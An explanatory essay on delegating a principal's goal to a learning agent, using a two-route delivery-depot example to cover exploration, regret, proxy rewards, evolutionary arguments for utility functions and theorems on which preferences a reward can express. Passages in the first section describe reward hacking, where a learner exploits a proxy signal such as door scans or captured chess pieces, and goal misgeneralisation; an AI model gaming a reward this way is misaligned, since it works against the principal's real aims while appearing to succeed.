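# Delegating a principal's objective to an agent that learns from experience

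## What is handed over when a goal is delegated to a learner?

Delegating an objective to a learning agent means giving it a measure of success and leaving it to find out how to score well by acting and observing the results. The principal is the party whose preferences the arrangement should serve. The agent, or learner, acts on the principal's behalf and changes its behaviour in response to the results. News websites delegate in this way when a program chooses which headline each visitor sees and counts the clicks. Some medical trials do too, by giving more of the later patients the treatments that have worked best so far. Slivkins (2019) gives both examples in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* and names medical trials as the original use of the method.

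Delegating a goal to a learner involves the principal's preferences, the numbers the agent receives, and the behaviour that results. Decision theory deals mainly with the preferences. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from reward, deals mainly with how the numbers turn into behaviour. A small invented example helps keep the three apart.

### A depot with two routes

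Suppose a depot sends out one parcel a day by van, and a program chooses route A or route B. The manager, who is the principal here, wants parcels to reach customers. Decision theorists describe such a preference with a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the principal prefers whichever of any two gambles has the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of $U$ over its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Here $U$ is 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 for one that comes back to the depot. If route A delivers with probability 0.6 and route B with probability 0.4, those are also their expected utilities, so the manager prefers A.

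The program has no access to $U$. After the trip on day $t$ it receives a reward, $r_t$, which is a number that its learning rule uses to change what it does next. Somebody has to compute that number from records, and the depot has two kinds. Customers confirm the parcels they receive. The driver also scans each parcel at the door, and does so even when nobody answers and the parcel goes back on the van. On a few trips the van never gets as far as the door, and then there is no scan. The records for the first ten trips on each route look like this:

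| | Parcels delivered | Parcels scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Route A, 10 trips | 6 | 7 |
| Route B, 10 trips | 4 | 9 |

The program chooses routes but cannot operate the scanner. As a general rule, Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the reward computation as outside the agent, because that computation defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

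A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. The depot has only one situation, so the possible policies are "take A", "take B" or a random mixture of the two. If the program also had weather data, a policy could be "A when it is dry, B when it rains".

An agent that acts many times needs a way of adding up rewards over time. The return from day $t$ onward is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

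where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and, when it is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an idea of the size of the effect: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a slight reason to be quick. With $\gamma = 0$ nothing beyond the immediate reward matters at all.

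The discount factor can decide the policy by itself. Suppose one action earns 1 now and another earns 2 three days later. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the later reward is worth $2 \times 0.9^3 \approx 1.46$, and the agent waits. At $\gamma = 0.7$ it is worth about 0.69, and the agent takes the 1. So a principal who sends the right rewards with the wrong discount factor has still handed over a different objective. (At the depot it makes no difference which route is better, since today's route has no effect on what is possible tomorrow.)

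### How trial and error picks a route

The simplest learner for this job keeps one average per route, written $Q(A)$ and $Q(B)$. Each day it goes through three steps.

1. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ it takes the route with the higher average. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks a route at random.
2. It receives the reward $r$ for that trip.
3. It moves the average for that route towards the reward: $Q \leftarrow Q + (r - Q)/n$, where $n$ is the number of trips on that route so far, including this one.

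The formula in the last step is the ordinary average, rearranged so that the program doesn't have to store old rewards. Computer scientists call the procedure ε-greedy. It is greedy because it mostly takes whatever looks best at the moment, and ε (epsilon) is the rate of random trials.

If the reward is a confirmed delivery, the averages after ten trips on each route are $Q(A) = 0.6$ and $Q(B) = 0.4$, so the program mostly takes A. If the eleventh trip on A fails, A's average falls to 6/11, about 0.55, which is still higher than B's. B would move ahead only after six failures in a row on A, with B's own average unchanged. If the reward is a scan instead, the same twenty trips give averages of 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B, and the program settles on B, even though the learning rule and the manager's wishes are the same.

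The first step includes random trials because, as Slivkins points out, the learner observes a reward only for the action it took and can discover that a neglected action is better only by trying it. Consider a version of the program with $\varepsilon = 0$ that tries each route once and then always follows the higher average, with deliveries as the reward. There is a 0.4 chance that A's first parcel comes back and a 0.4 chance that B's gets through, so both happen with probability 0.16. From then on A's average stays at 0, because the program never takes A again, and B's average can never fall to 0. The van drives the worse route permanently, even though the reward is accurate. A longer trial period reduces this risk but does not remove it. Even after ten trips on each route, B will have more deliveries than A about one time in eight.

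Exploration has a price too, and researchers measure the total loss as regret. Over $T$ trips,

$$\text{Reg}(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action on trip $t$, $\mu(a)$ is the long-run average reward of action $a$, and $\mu^*$ is that of the best action. In words, it is the difference between what the best fixed policy would have earned and what the learner's actual choices earn, on average. Slivkins explains the name as the cost of not knowing in advance which action is best. If ε stays fixed, regret grows in proportion to $T$, because the random trips never stop. If ε shrinks over time, roughly as $t^{-1/3}$, then Slivkins shows that total regret grows only about as fast as $t^{2/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the regret per trip falls towards zero.

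Regret counts units of reward, and at the depot this matters a good deal. Treat the ten-trip figures as the true long-run rates, fix ε at 0.1, and let each learner already have its two averages in the right order. Each then takes its favoured route on 95% of trips, since half of the random picks land there as well. Over 1,000 trips the expected results are these:

| Reward | Favoured route | Regret, in units of its own reward | Deliveries lost compared with always taking A |
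|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | A | 10 | 10 |
| Scans | B | 10 | 190 |

The two learners perform equally well by the standard measure, but the manager loses 19 times as many parcels when the reward is scans. This loss grows as the scan learner gets better at earning its reward. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers the scan learner's regret to 1 scan but raises the manager's loss to 199 parcels.

### Installing a goal and paying for one

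Economists study delegation as the principal–agent problem, in which the agent has interests of its own. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) describes the principal in this framework as offering a contract that ties payment to outcomes. The depot program is a different sort of agent because it has no preference for either route before the first reward arrives.

Suppose instead that a human driver chooses the route, earns a bonus of $b$ pounds for each delivery, and would give up £1 a trip to avoid the extra effort of route A. A driver who cares about average earnings net of effort picks A only if $0.6b - 1 > 0.4b$, so the bonus must be more than £5. The program picks A for any positive $b$ because its choice depends only on the reward.

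LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes the same distinction. People bring their own values to the relationship, whereas somebody programs an AI system's objectives, so a conflict of objectives arises there because nobody can specify the objective completely and correctly. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, see an advantage in this, because a designer can program an AI agent's "utility", or have it learned from data, which gives more control than wages do. They also point out that AI agents lack the built-in common sense and standards that help people when an instruction is ambiguous. A driver on a bonus per scan would at least understand that the depot had not meant to pay for undelivered parcels, even if the driver didn't act on that, whereas the program has only the scan count to go on.

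The idea of an agent with no goal of its own fits the depot program, whose averages start out empty. It probably fits a large language model less well, because the model starts any new task with tendencies from its earlier training. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that it is less clear how AI agents respond to incentives than how people do, and that the agents' responses depend on how developers trained and fine-tuned them.

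### Where the transfer can fail

The reward signal may not capture the manager's preferences. Suppose the manager also minds if the same street goes without a delivery two days running. Whether today's trip was good then depends on yesterday's. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, cannot reflect this unless the description of today's situation includes a record of yesterday. Murphy gives an example from the video game Minecraft, where a single moment of play may not show whether a player has followed an instruction to shear a sheep. The researchers who built MineDojo, a training environment based on the game, therefore trained a reward model that scored the last several frames together. Much of reinforcement learning rests on what Sutton and Barto's chapter calls the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single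 numerical signal. Murphy answers that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes, and specifically on what conditions the principal's preferences satisfy.

Even when a suitable reward exists, the principal may send a different one that does not carry their preferences. The scan log is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for the utility function but differs from it. Moving the van from A to B raises scans from 7 to 9 in ten and cuts deliveries from 6 to 4. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers the principal's utility. It requires no cunning, since the program in this example only compares two averages. People often choose proxies with good intentions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, which usually helps a player win, because the program might find a way to capture pieces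 even at the cost of losing the game. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield with comparing the reward to what economists call an incomplete contract, one that leaves some cases out. In this comparison, reward hacking occurs in the cases left out.

Even with the right preferences and the right reward, the learner may not arrive at the intended policy, as with the program that stopped taking route A after one returned parcel. Murphy describes a more common difficulty, sparse reward, where the reward is zero for almost every action in almost every situation, so the learner has little to learn from. Suppose the depot gave a reward of 1 only for a month of 20 trips with no returned parcels. This reward ranks the routes correctly, since A is more likely than B to earn it. But a van that always took A would have such a month about once in 27,000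 months, and until then the program would receive only zeros on both routes. A learner can also earn plenty of reward in training and then competently pursue a different goal in new situations, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

These faults can produce the same behavior. If the van takes route B every day, the program may have stopped exploring too early, or it may be working correctly with the scan log as its reward. In the first case, more random trips will raise route A's average until the program switches back to it. In the second, more learning will only confirm route B, so the depot has to base the reward on something else.

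## Why give a learner a goal instead of instructions?

The depot manager could skip the learning and write "always take route A" into the program. If the delivery rates were known and never changed, this would be the better choice, because it would waste no parcels on trial runs along route B. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, make the same point about any choice between accepting and rejecting an option. If the chances of success never change, the problem is trivial, and the designer need only reward the right action or penalise the wrong one.

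A goal is useful when the principal and the agent have different knowledge. The manager knows that a delivered parcel is worth more than a returned one, and that this will still be true next year, but doesn't know which road will be closed in March. The program sees the result of every trip, so it can find out which route is working. The principal can therefore supply the values needed to calculate expected utility, and the agent can learn the probabilities.

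### Natural selection as the principal

The clearest formal treatment of this argument comes from economists who ask why people have preferences at all. They treat evolution as the principal and the individual as the agent, an analogy that *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) credits to Kenneth Binmore (1994). Fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring, takes the place of the principal's utility function. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) calls the set-up a metaphor for the long-run result of trial and error, in which the individuals whose inherited preferences lead to the most offspring come to dominate the population. These economists do not suppose that natural selection wants anything, and when they write that evolution "knows" something, they mean that it has been true for long enough for selection to act on it.

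Robson and Robalino compare the individual to the manager of a firm, who knows far more than the owner about daily operations. A forager can see where the game is this week, so Binmore described individuals as mother nature's "eyes". But a forager has too little experience to learn the long-term benefits of a balanced diet. Generations of ancestors together had enough experience, and those who happened to like a varied diet left more descendants.

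Selection, the principal here, can shape the agent's preferences directly, as the depot's programmer can and a firm's owner cannot. But Rayo and Robson point out that it cannot pass its information to the agent directly, even though both sides would gain from sharing it. Samuelson and Swinkels explain why a taste is easier to pass on than a fact. If some individuals like carrots a little more than others do, selection favours whichever taste works best, however complicated the chemistry of vitamin A may be. Producing a brain that understood the chemistry would require searching a vastly larger space of possible designs. They add that a fairly complete description of basic grammar, of which people seem to have some inborn knowledge, takes a couple of dozen pages, whereas a summary of what is known about nutrition would take thousands.

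### A rule of thumb that needs no probabilities

*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) gives the formal result for a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice between actions, called arms, whose payoffs follow unknown probability distributions. The choice between the depot's two routes is an example. In Robson's model, each arm yields varying amounts of food or other consumption, and the rate of consumption determines the rate of producing offspring. The individual has a large but finite number of tries.

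The rule of thumb in the model has two stages:

1. Try the two arms in turn, and keep a running total of how far one is ahead of the other in utility.
2. When the lead passes a fixed threshold, take the leading arm from then on.

The individual never estimates a probability and, unlike the ε-greedy program, never chooses at random. At the depot, with one unit of utility per delivery and delivery rates of 0.6 and 0.4, a van with a threshold of 5 parcels takes an average of 48 trips to settle on a route and picks the worse one about 1.7% of the time. With a threshold of 3, it takes about 25 trips and picks the worse route 8% of the time. Someone with thousands of trips ahead can use a much higher threshold, which makes both the chance of error and the share of time spent on trials very small. Robson shows that this kind of rule leads to the evolutionary optimum for any distributions, provided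 the utility it adds up is the expected rate of offspring.

An individual that learns to maximize food may not maximize offspring. Suppose offspring arrive at a rate equal to the square root of daily food, so 4 units of food give a rate of 2 and 9 units give a rate of 3. One patch always provides 4 units. The other provides 9 units half the time and nothing otherwise. An individual that adds up food will settle on the risky patch, because it averages 4.5 units. But the risky patch yields offspring at an average rate of only 1.5, compared with 2 for the safe one. The same learning rule would lead to the safe patch if it added up the square roots of daily food instead.

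Robson also proves that, conversely, any rule that is optimal for all distributions must have this utility function implicit in its choices. To see why, suppose the risky patch gives 9 units with probability $p$. Its expected offspring rate is $3p$, so an optimal rule must choose the risky patch when $p$ is above 2/3 and the safe one when $p$ is below 2/3. These choices imply that the individual values 4 units at two-thirds of 9 units. An individual who switched at any other point would choose wrongly for some values of $p$ (one who maximized expected food would switch at 4/9). Repeating the exercise with other amounts of food recovers the whole function, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Economists call this revealed preference. It describes only the choices, and the rule that produces them need not contain anything that looks like a utility function.

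Some evidence suggests that animals can do the learning this requires. Robson's survey, *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), describes a 1978 experiment in which Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor gave great tits a choice between two feeding options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early to gain information, and came within 5% of the best possible total. Reaching the exact maximum often takes a strategy that Robson calls dauntingly complex.

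Expected offspring is the right quantity to maximise only if one individual's luck is independent of another's. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, compares two types that both average 1.5 offspring. Each member of the first type has 1 or 2 offspring, decided by its own coin toss, and the population grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation. A single toss decides for all members of the second type, so their population either doubles or stays the same size, and its long-run growth factor is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, per generation. After 100 generations the first type will typically be about 360 times as numerous. When risks are shared this way, selection favours the highest expected logarithm of offspring, so the right function to give the agents depends on whether they all face the same risk together.

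### Two foods and two locations

Robson and Robalino use a simpler model to compare a goal with fixed instructions. A forager can look for several foods, each at several locations. A search for food $i$ at location $j$ succeeds with probability $p^i_j$. Searches are so frequent that luck averages out, and a forager who spends a share $w_i$ of the time on food $i$ collects it at the steady rate $w_i p^i_j$. Offspring then arrive at the rate

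$$\lambda(w_1 p^1_{j_1},\; w_2 p^2_{j_2},\; \dots)$$

where $j_i$ is the location chosen for food $i$. The function $\lambda$, called flow fitness, rises with the supply of every food.

If the same probabilities have held for a very long time, selection can fix the behaviour itself. The best plan is to look for each food where it is easiest to find and to divide the time to maximise $\lambda$. Robson and Robalino consider this case implausible, because local conditions usually change too fast for selection to keep up. In the more realistic case, only the forager can observe the probabilities. It can still reach the optimum if it inherits $\lambda$ as a utility function, together with the motivation to maximise it, and works out the best plan from the probabilities it observes.

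For an illustration, take two foods and let $\lambda(x, y) = \sqrt{xy}$, so that a diet of only one food is worthless. With this function the best division of time is always half and half. The chances of success are as follows:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Food 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Food 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The best fixed instructions send the forager to location 2 for food 1 and to location 1 for food 2. Flow fitness is then $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.346$. If each food's probabilities at the two locations swap, the same instructions send the forager to the poorer location for both foods, and flow fitness falls by almost two-thirds to $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.122$. A forager who has the utility function and notices the change swaps locations and still gets 0.346.

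It may seem unfair to compare the forager with instructions that ignore the possibility of a swap. If both sets of conditions are equally likely, the best fixed instructions hedge by dividing each search evenly between the locations:

| | Usual conditions | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions written for the usual conditions | 0.346 | 0.122 |
| Instructions that hedge | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| Utility function plus observation | 0.346 | 0.346 |

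Hedging removes the worst case but gives up nearly a third of what is attainable, in good years and bad.

The last row assumes that the forager loses nothing by observing. Suppose it spends the first tenth of life trying both locations equally, averaging 0.237, and then knows which is better. Its lifetime average is about 0.335. Instructions written for the usual conditions beat this only if those conditions hold in more than about 95% of lifetimes. If learning took half a lifetime, that threshold would drop to about 76%. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) studies the same trade-off by comparing foragers that learn with foragers whose rules for leaving a food patch are genetically fixed. There too, the value of information depends on what the forager gives up to collect it.

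### What the argument assumes

The value of outcomes has to be stable for a goal to work well. If food 1 lost all its nutritional value and fitness came to depend on food 2 alone, a forager with the old $\lambda$ would still track both foods expertly and spend half of every day on the useless one. Its supply of food 2 would be 0.3 when it could be 0.6. Learning where the food is wouldn't help, because experience changes the forager's probabilities but not its utility function.

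Local conditions have to vary, or instructions would be enough, and the agent has to be able to observe or learn them in time. Samuelson and Swinkels separate two kinds of fact on this basis. Migration routes and the best hunting techniques changed quickly over human evolution, but people could see the changes, and a couple of unusual years were a good guide to the next. The risk of famine was much more stable, and experience was a poor guide to it, since many generations of plenty can still end in famine the following year. A forager who learned about famine in the way people learn about migration would grow careless after a long run of good harvests. So the right division of labour depends on who has the better evidence about each fact, and some probabilities belong on the principal's side along with the values. (The value of food is itself a case of this, because one lifetime produces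 too few offspring to show which foods lead to more of them.)

### Could specialised rules do the job?

Jack Vromen doubts that any of this explains how people actually choose. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003), he objects that Robson compares only two designs: a creature whose every choice is innate and a creature that reasons flexibly from a fixed utility function. Evolutionary psychologists and researchers on heuristics favour another possibility, a collection of specialised mechanisms that each respond to particular cues. One might guide the search for food and another the avoidance of predators. Each can take a conditional form, such as "if A holds, do X; if B holds, do Y", so behaviour adapts to circumstances without any general capacity to compare options. Vromen reports that supporters of this design claim it saves time and computation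 and, in recurring situations, makes fewer mistakes than deliberate choice.

The foods-and-locations example supports Vromen's view surprisingly well. The rule "look for each food where you have lately found most of it, and divide the day equally" reaches 0.346 both before and after the swap, and a forager who follows it needs no utility function. Robson's own learning procedure is similar to this rule, since simple heuristics correspond roughly to what biologists call rules of thumb (Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, 2005).

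The simple rule works because the two searches don't compete. Suppose instead that the forager must find both foods at one camp. Camp X offers chances of 0.8 for food 1 and 0.1 for food 2, and camp Y offers 0.4 for each. A mechanism for finding food 1 selects X, and a mechanism for finding food 2 selects Y. With time divided equally, Y is better, with a flow fitness of 0.2 against 0.141 at X. If the chance of finding food 2 at X rises to 0.3, each mechanism still selects the same camp, but X is now better, with a flow fitness of 0.245. A further rule could settle the conflict, but to get every such case right it would have to rank the camps exactly as $\lambda$ does. This is the point of Robson's converse, and it holds however the forager's brain is organised.

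Vromen accepts that the choices made under an optimal strategy must reflect the utility function. He argues that this isn't evidence of an inner utility function, because the choices of an animal with fully innate behaviour could reflect it too. He is right about this, and also that a utility function isn't enough without the ability to use it. Robson's rule requires the individual to remember a running total, perhaps for a long time. Vromen thinks our ancestors more likely used a rule without memory, staying with an option after a good result and switching after a bad one. At the depot, a van that followed that rule would take route A on 60% of trips and deliver 52% of its parcels. Always taking A delivers 60%, and choosing at random delivers 50%. So most of the benefit of having the right goal depends on the learning that goes with it.

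Some arguments for utility functions are weaker than they look. Robson notes that with $N$ foods, nature could specify the better one in each of $N(N-1)/2$ pairs or assign $N$ utilities. For 100 foods, that means 4,950 instructions or 100 numbers. Vromen calls the pairwise format arbitrary, and a single ranked list would also have just 100 entries. Numbers become necessary only when the choice involves chances or quantities, as it did with the two patches. Rayo and Robson suggest that an intelligent animal that draws inferences is likely to be more efficient than one with an immense list of actions for every contingency, though they call this speculative. Their argument counts against the immense list, but much less against a modest set of conditional rules.

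The remaining disagreement is about how much novelty there was. Robson's theorem concerns individuals who must do well under any distribution, while the specialised mechanisms only have to work in the situations that shaped them. Vromen concedes that a general device could do better under massive novelty, despite its greater drawbacks, but he doubts that humans evolved one. He also fairly objects that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors faced the problems in his models.

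For a principal deciding what to hand over, the history of the human brain matters less than where the specialised rules would come from. Natural selection could produce good rules because the same problems recurred over many generations. A principal who delegates because conditions are unfamiliar has no such record. The depot manager can write "take B when the bridge on route A is closed", and the agent then needs no trial runs to learn that rule, but the manager can write it only after thinking of the possibility that the bridge might close.

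## Which preferences can be written as a reward?

The depot manager had a utility function from the start, and the forager inherited one. Most principals start only with preferences among outcomes, which they have to turn into numbers that the agent receives one step at a time. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, implies that this is always possible. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a step-by-step reward exists if and only if the principal's preferences satisfy five axioms, four of which are older than reinforcement learning.

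### Four axioms for a utility function

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the older four axioms in the 1940s. These concern lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. $A \succsim B$ means the principal likes lottery $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $A \sim B$ means the principal likes them equally. The mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. Suppose a parcel sent from the depot can arrive today, arrive tomorrow or come back.

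1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$. The manager must be able to compare a late parcel with a scratched van. Calling them equally bad is fine, but declining to compare them is not.
2. Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. A manager who ranks today above tomorrow, and tomorrow above a return, must rank today above a return.
3. Independence: $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for any $C$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a flood sends the parcel back whichever service the manager books. If the manager would choose the same-day service without the flood, the chance of a flood is no reason to switch.
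4. Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then some $p$ gives $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$. Some chance of delivery today, with a return otherwise, must be exactly as good as certain delivery tomorrow.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the principal always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u$. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to construct $u$. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability $p$ at which the principal likes that outcome exactly as much as a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. For example, if delivery today is the best outcome, and the manager likes certain delivery tomorrow exactly as much as a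 70% chance of delivery today and a 30% chance of the worst outcome, then $u(\text{tomorrow}) = 0.7$.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Any function $au + b$ with $a > 0$, called a positive affine transformation of $u$, represents the same preferences, and no other function does. With $a = 20$ and $b = 10$, the three utilities become 30, 24 and 10. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. A utility of 24 means nothing by itself, but on either scale delivery tomorrow is 70% of the way from a return to delivery today.

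### From whole histories to single steps

An agent that acts every day produces a history, and the theorem assigns one number to each complete history. With two possible results a day, a 30-day month has more than a billion possible histories. A reward needs only one number for each kind of day, but it can represent the principal's preferences only if they have some extra structure.

The fifth axiom describes that structure. Let $t$ be a single step, and let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery in which step $t$ comes first and $A$ follows. Putting the same step in front of two futures must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which may depend on the step but not on the futures. In terms of utilities, $u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$. Moving the negative terms across and dividing by $1 + \gamma(t)$ makes each side the expected utility of a lottery,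 so Bowling and colleagues can state the axiom without mentioning utility at all:

$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A$$

where $q = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$. They call this axiom temporal γ-indifference. The case $\gamma(t) = 1$, which makes $q$ one half, is the easiest to picture. A coin decides between a good week and a bad week, and one of the two will start a day late. The manager must not care which one.

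According to their Markov reward theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $h$ is the rest of the history and the empty history has utility 0. The proof that the axioms are sufficient is short. Let $A$ be $h$ and let $B$ be the empty history, so that the difference equation becomes $u(t \cdot h) - u(t) = \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, and then define $r(t)$ as $u(t)$. Applying the formula again to each later step gives the familiar discounted sum.

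The reward is less flexible than the utility function. The principal can multiply every reward by the same positive number without changing the preferences it represents, but adding a constant to every reward can change them, because longer histories collect the constant more times. For example, a penalty of 1 for every hour on the road favours short trips. Adding 2 to every hour's reward turns that penalty into a reward of 1, so the longest trip becomes the best.

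The discount here can vary from step to step, and Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a reason to allow this. A walker follows a cliff forever along one of three paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Jumping down from the middle path is worth 80 if the walker does it at once and 70 if the walker takes one more step first. Jumping down from the high path is worth 70 at once and 60 after one more step. With a fixed discount of 0.9, an extra step on the middle path must have a reward of −2, since $-2 + 0.9 \times 80 = 70$. Repeating that step forever is then worth −20. The same calculation gives −30 for the high path, so the middle path is worth more than the high path, when it should be worth less. Any other fixed discount below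 1 also puts the middle path ahead by 10. If the discount can vary, a reward of 0 with a discount of 0.875 for each middle step, and a reward of 25 with a discount of 0.5 for each high step, give all the right values.

Pitis also proves that there is always a fixed-discount reward that gives the best policy its correct value, so the errors affect only the other policies. These errors still matter to a principal whose agent is learning, because the agent spends much of its time following suboptimal policies.

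Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh offer a more intuitive way for a principal to check the fifth axiom. Their test, memorylessness, requires that what has already happened never change which of two futures the principal prefers. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with discounts that may exceed 1. The manager who minds if a street goes two days without a delivery fails the test, because yesterday's deliveries affect which plan the manager prefers for today.

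### When the principal observes more than the agent

So far the preferences and the reward have concerned the same stream of events. At the depot they don't, since the manager reads the delivery records and the program knows only which route it took. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by defining the preferences over histories of the designer's observations. Write $\bar{o}_i$ for what the manager observes at step $i$. If preferences over these histories satisfy the five axioms, the manager can compute a suitable reward and discount from each observation and send the program

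$$r_i = \gamma(\bar{o}_1)\,\gamma(\bar{o}_2)\cdots\gamma(\bar{o}_{i-1})\;r(\bar{o}_i)$$

This number already includes the discount, so the program's task is simply to earn the largest expected sum.

This arrangement allows more goals to be expressed. A preference about consecutive days depends on what happened yesterday, which the manager's log can record. But the theorem guarantees only that the right signal exists. A program with no record of yesterday's route would receive different rewards in cases it cannot tell apart, so it could not learn to alternate routes.

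### Goals that depend on the past

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known counterexample to the reward hypothesis. A designer wants an agent to take different actions in two states, but doesn't care which action goes with which state. At the depot, this could mean taking one route in the morning and the other in the afternoon, to spread the traffic. Let the morning rewards be $m_A$ and $m_B$ and the afternoon rewards $n_A$ and $n_B$. The acceptable plans earn $m_A + n_B$ and $m_B + n_A$, and the unacceptable ones earn $m_A + n_A$ and $m_B + n_B$. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable plans can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Memorylessness fails here because route B is the better choice in the afternoon only if the van took route A in the morning.

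Many sets of acceptable policies have no matching reward. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. For a known environment, their algorithm either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

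A principal can always write a reward for a single policy that fixes one action for each state. The reward is +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh). The manager could reward A in the morning and B in the afternoon to spread the traffic. But this amounts to writing instructions, and the manager must know the right action in every state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) sets a stricter requirement. The reward must rank all policies correctly, because the agent will probably never find the best one in a complex environment.

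Abel and colleagues also found goals that a reward can express in each of several environments, though no single reward works in all of them. They conclude that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will face. That is awkward for a principal who delegates because conditions are uncertain. Bowling and colleagues avoid this problem by defining preferences over histories without reference to any environment, so a reward that satisfies their theorem is correct in every environment.

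Some kinds of caution also depend on the past. The forager in the earlier example added up the square roots of daily food, which is an ordinary step-by-step reward. Suppose it instead maximizes the expected square root of its lifetime total. If it has gathered nothing so far, the safe patch's certain 4 units still beat the risky patch's even chance of 9 or nothing. Once it has gathered 100 units, the risky patch is better, with an expected square root of about 10.22 against 10.20 for the safe patch. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that no Markov reward can represent a curved function of the total return.

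All of these goals have a utility function over whole histories, and Bowling and colleagues point out that this is enough for a reward with memory:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

The reward for each step is the change in utility from adding that step to the history so far. The rewards sum to the utility of the whole history because the intermediate terms cancel. For the two daily trips, the reward is 0 in the morning and 1 in the afternoon if the van changes route.

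A reward that depends on the entire history requires somebody to remember it, which in general is too much for a limited agent or observer. It also makes learning harder. The program improved its choices by averaging the results of many similar trips, and a reward that treats every history as a separate case leaves it with almost nothing to average. Many goals need far less memory. The depot has to store one route, and the forager one running total. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) surveys ways to represent goals, including reward machines, which track the stage a task has reached without storing everything that led up to it.

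### Constraints and variance penalties

Memory does not help if no utility function represents the preferences. Suppose the principal wants the highest expected earnings, provided that the expected safety margin is at least 0. There are three options, W, X and Y.

| Option | Expected earnings | Expected safety margin | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| X | 5 | −1 | No |
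| Y | 1 | +1 | Yes |
| Equal mix of W and Y | 1.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| Equal mix of X and Y | 3 | 0 | Yes |

The principal prefers W to X because X fails the condition. Mixing each equally with Y reverses the order, because both mixtures meet the condition and the one containing X earns more. This reversal violates independence. The principal's preferences also violate continuity. The principal ranks W above Y and Y above X, but any mixture of W with even a little X fails the condition and ranks below Y, so no mixture of W and X is exactly as good as Y.

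Adding a penalty for unsafe choices does not solve the problem. If the reward is earnings plus $\lambda$ times the margin, ranking W above X requires $\lambda > 3$, but ranking the mixtures correctly requires $\lambda < 3$. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can represent a combination of several objectives only if the combination amounts to a fixed weighting of this kind. Apart from trivial cases, that rules out constraints, strict priorities and goals that maximise whichever objective is doing worst. The 2023 paper *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* proves that several rewards used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the two daily trips, one reward could count trips on A and another could count trips on B, with at least one of each required.

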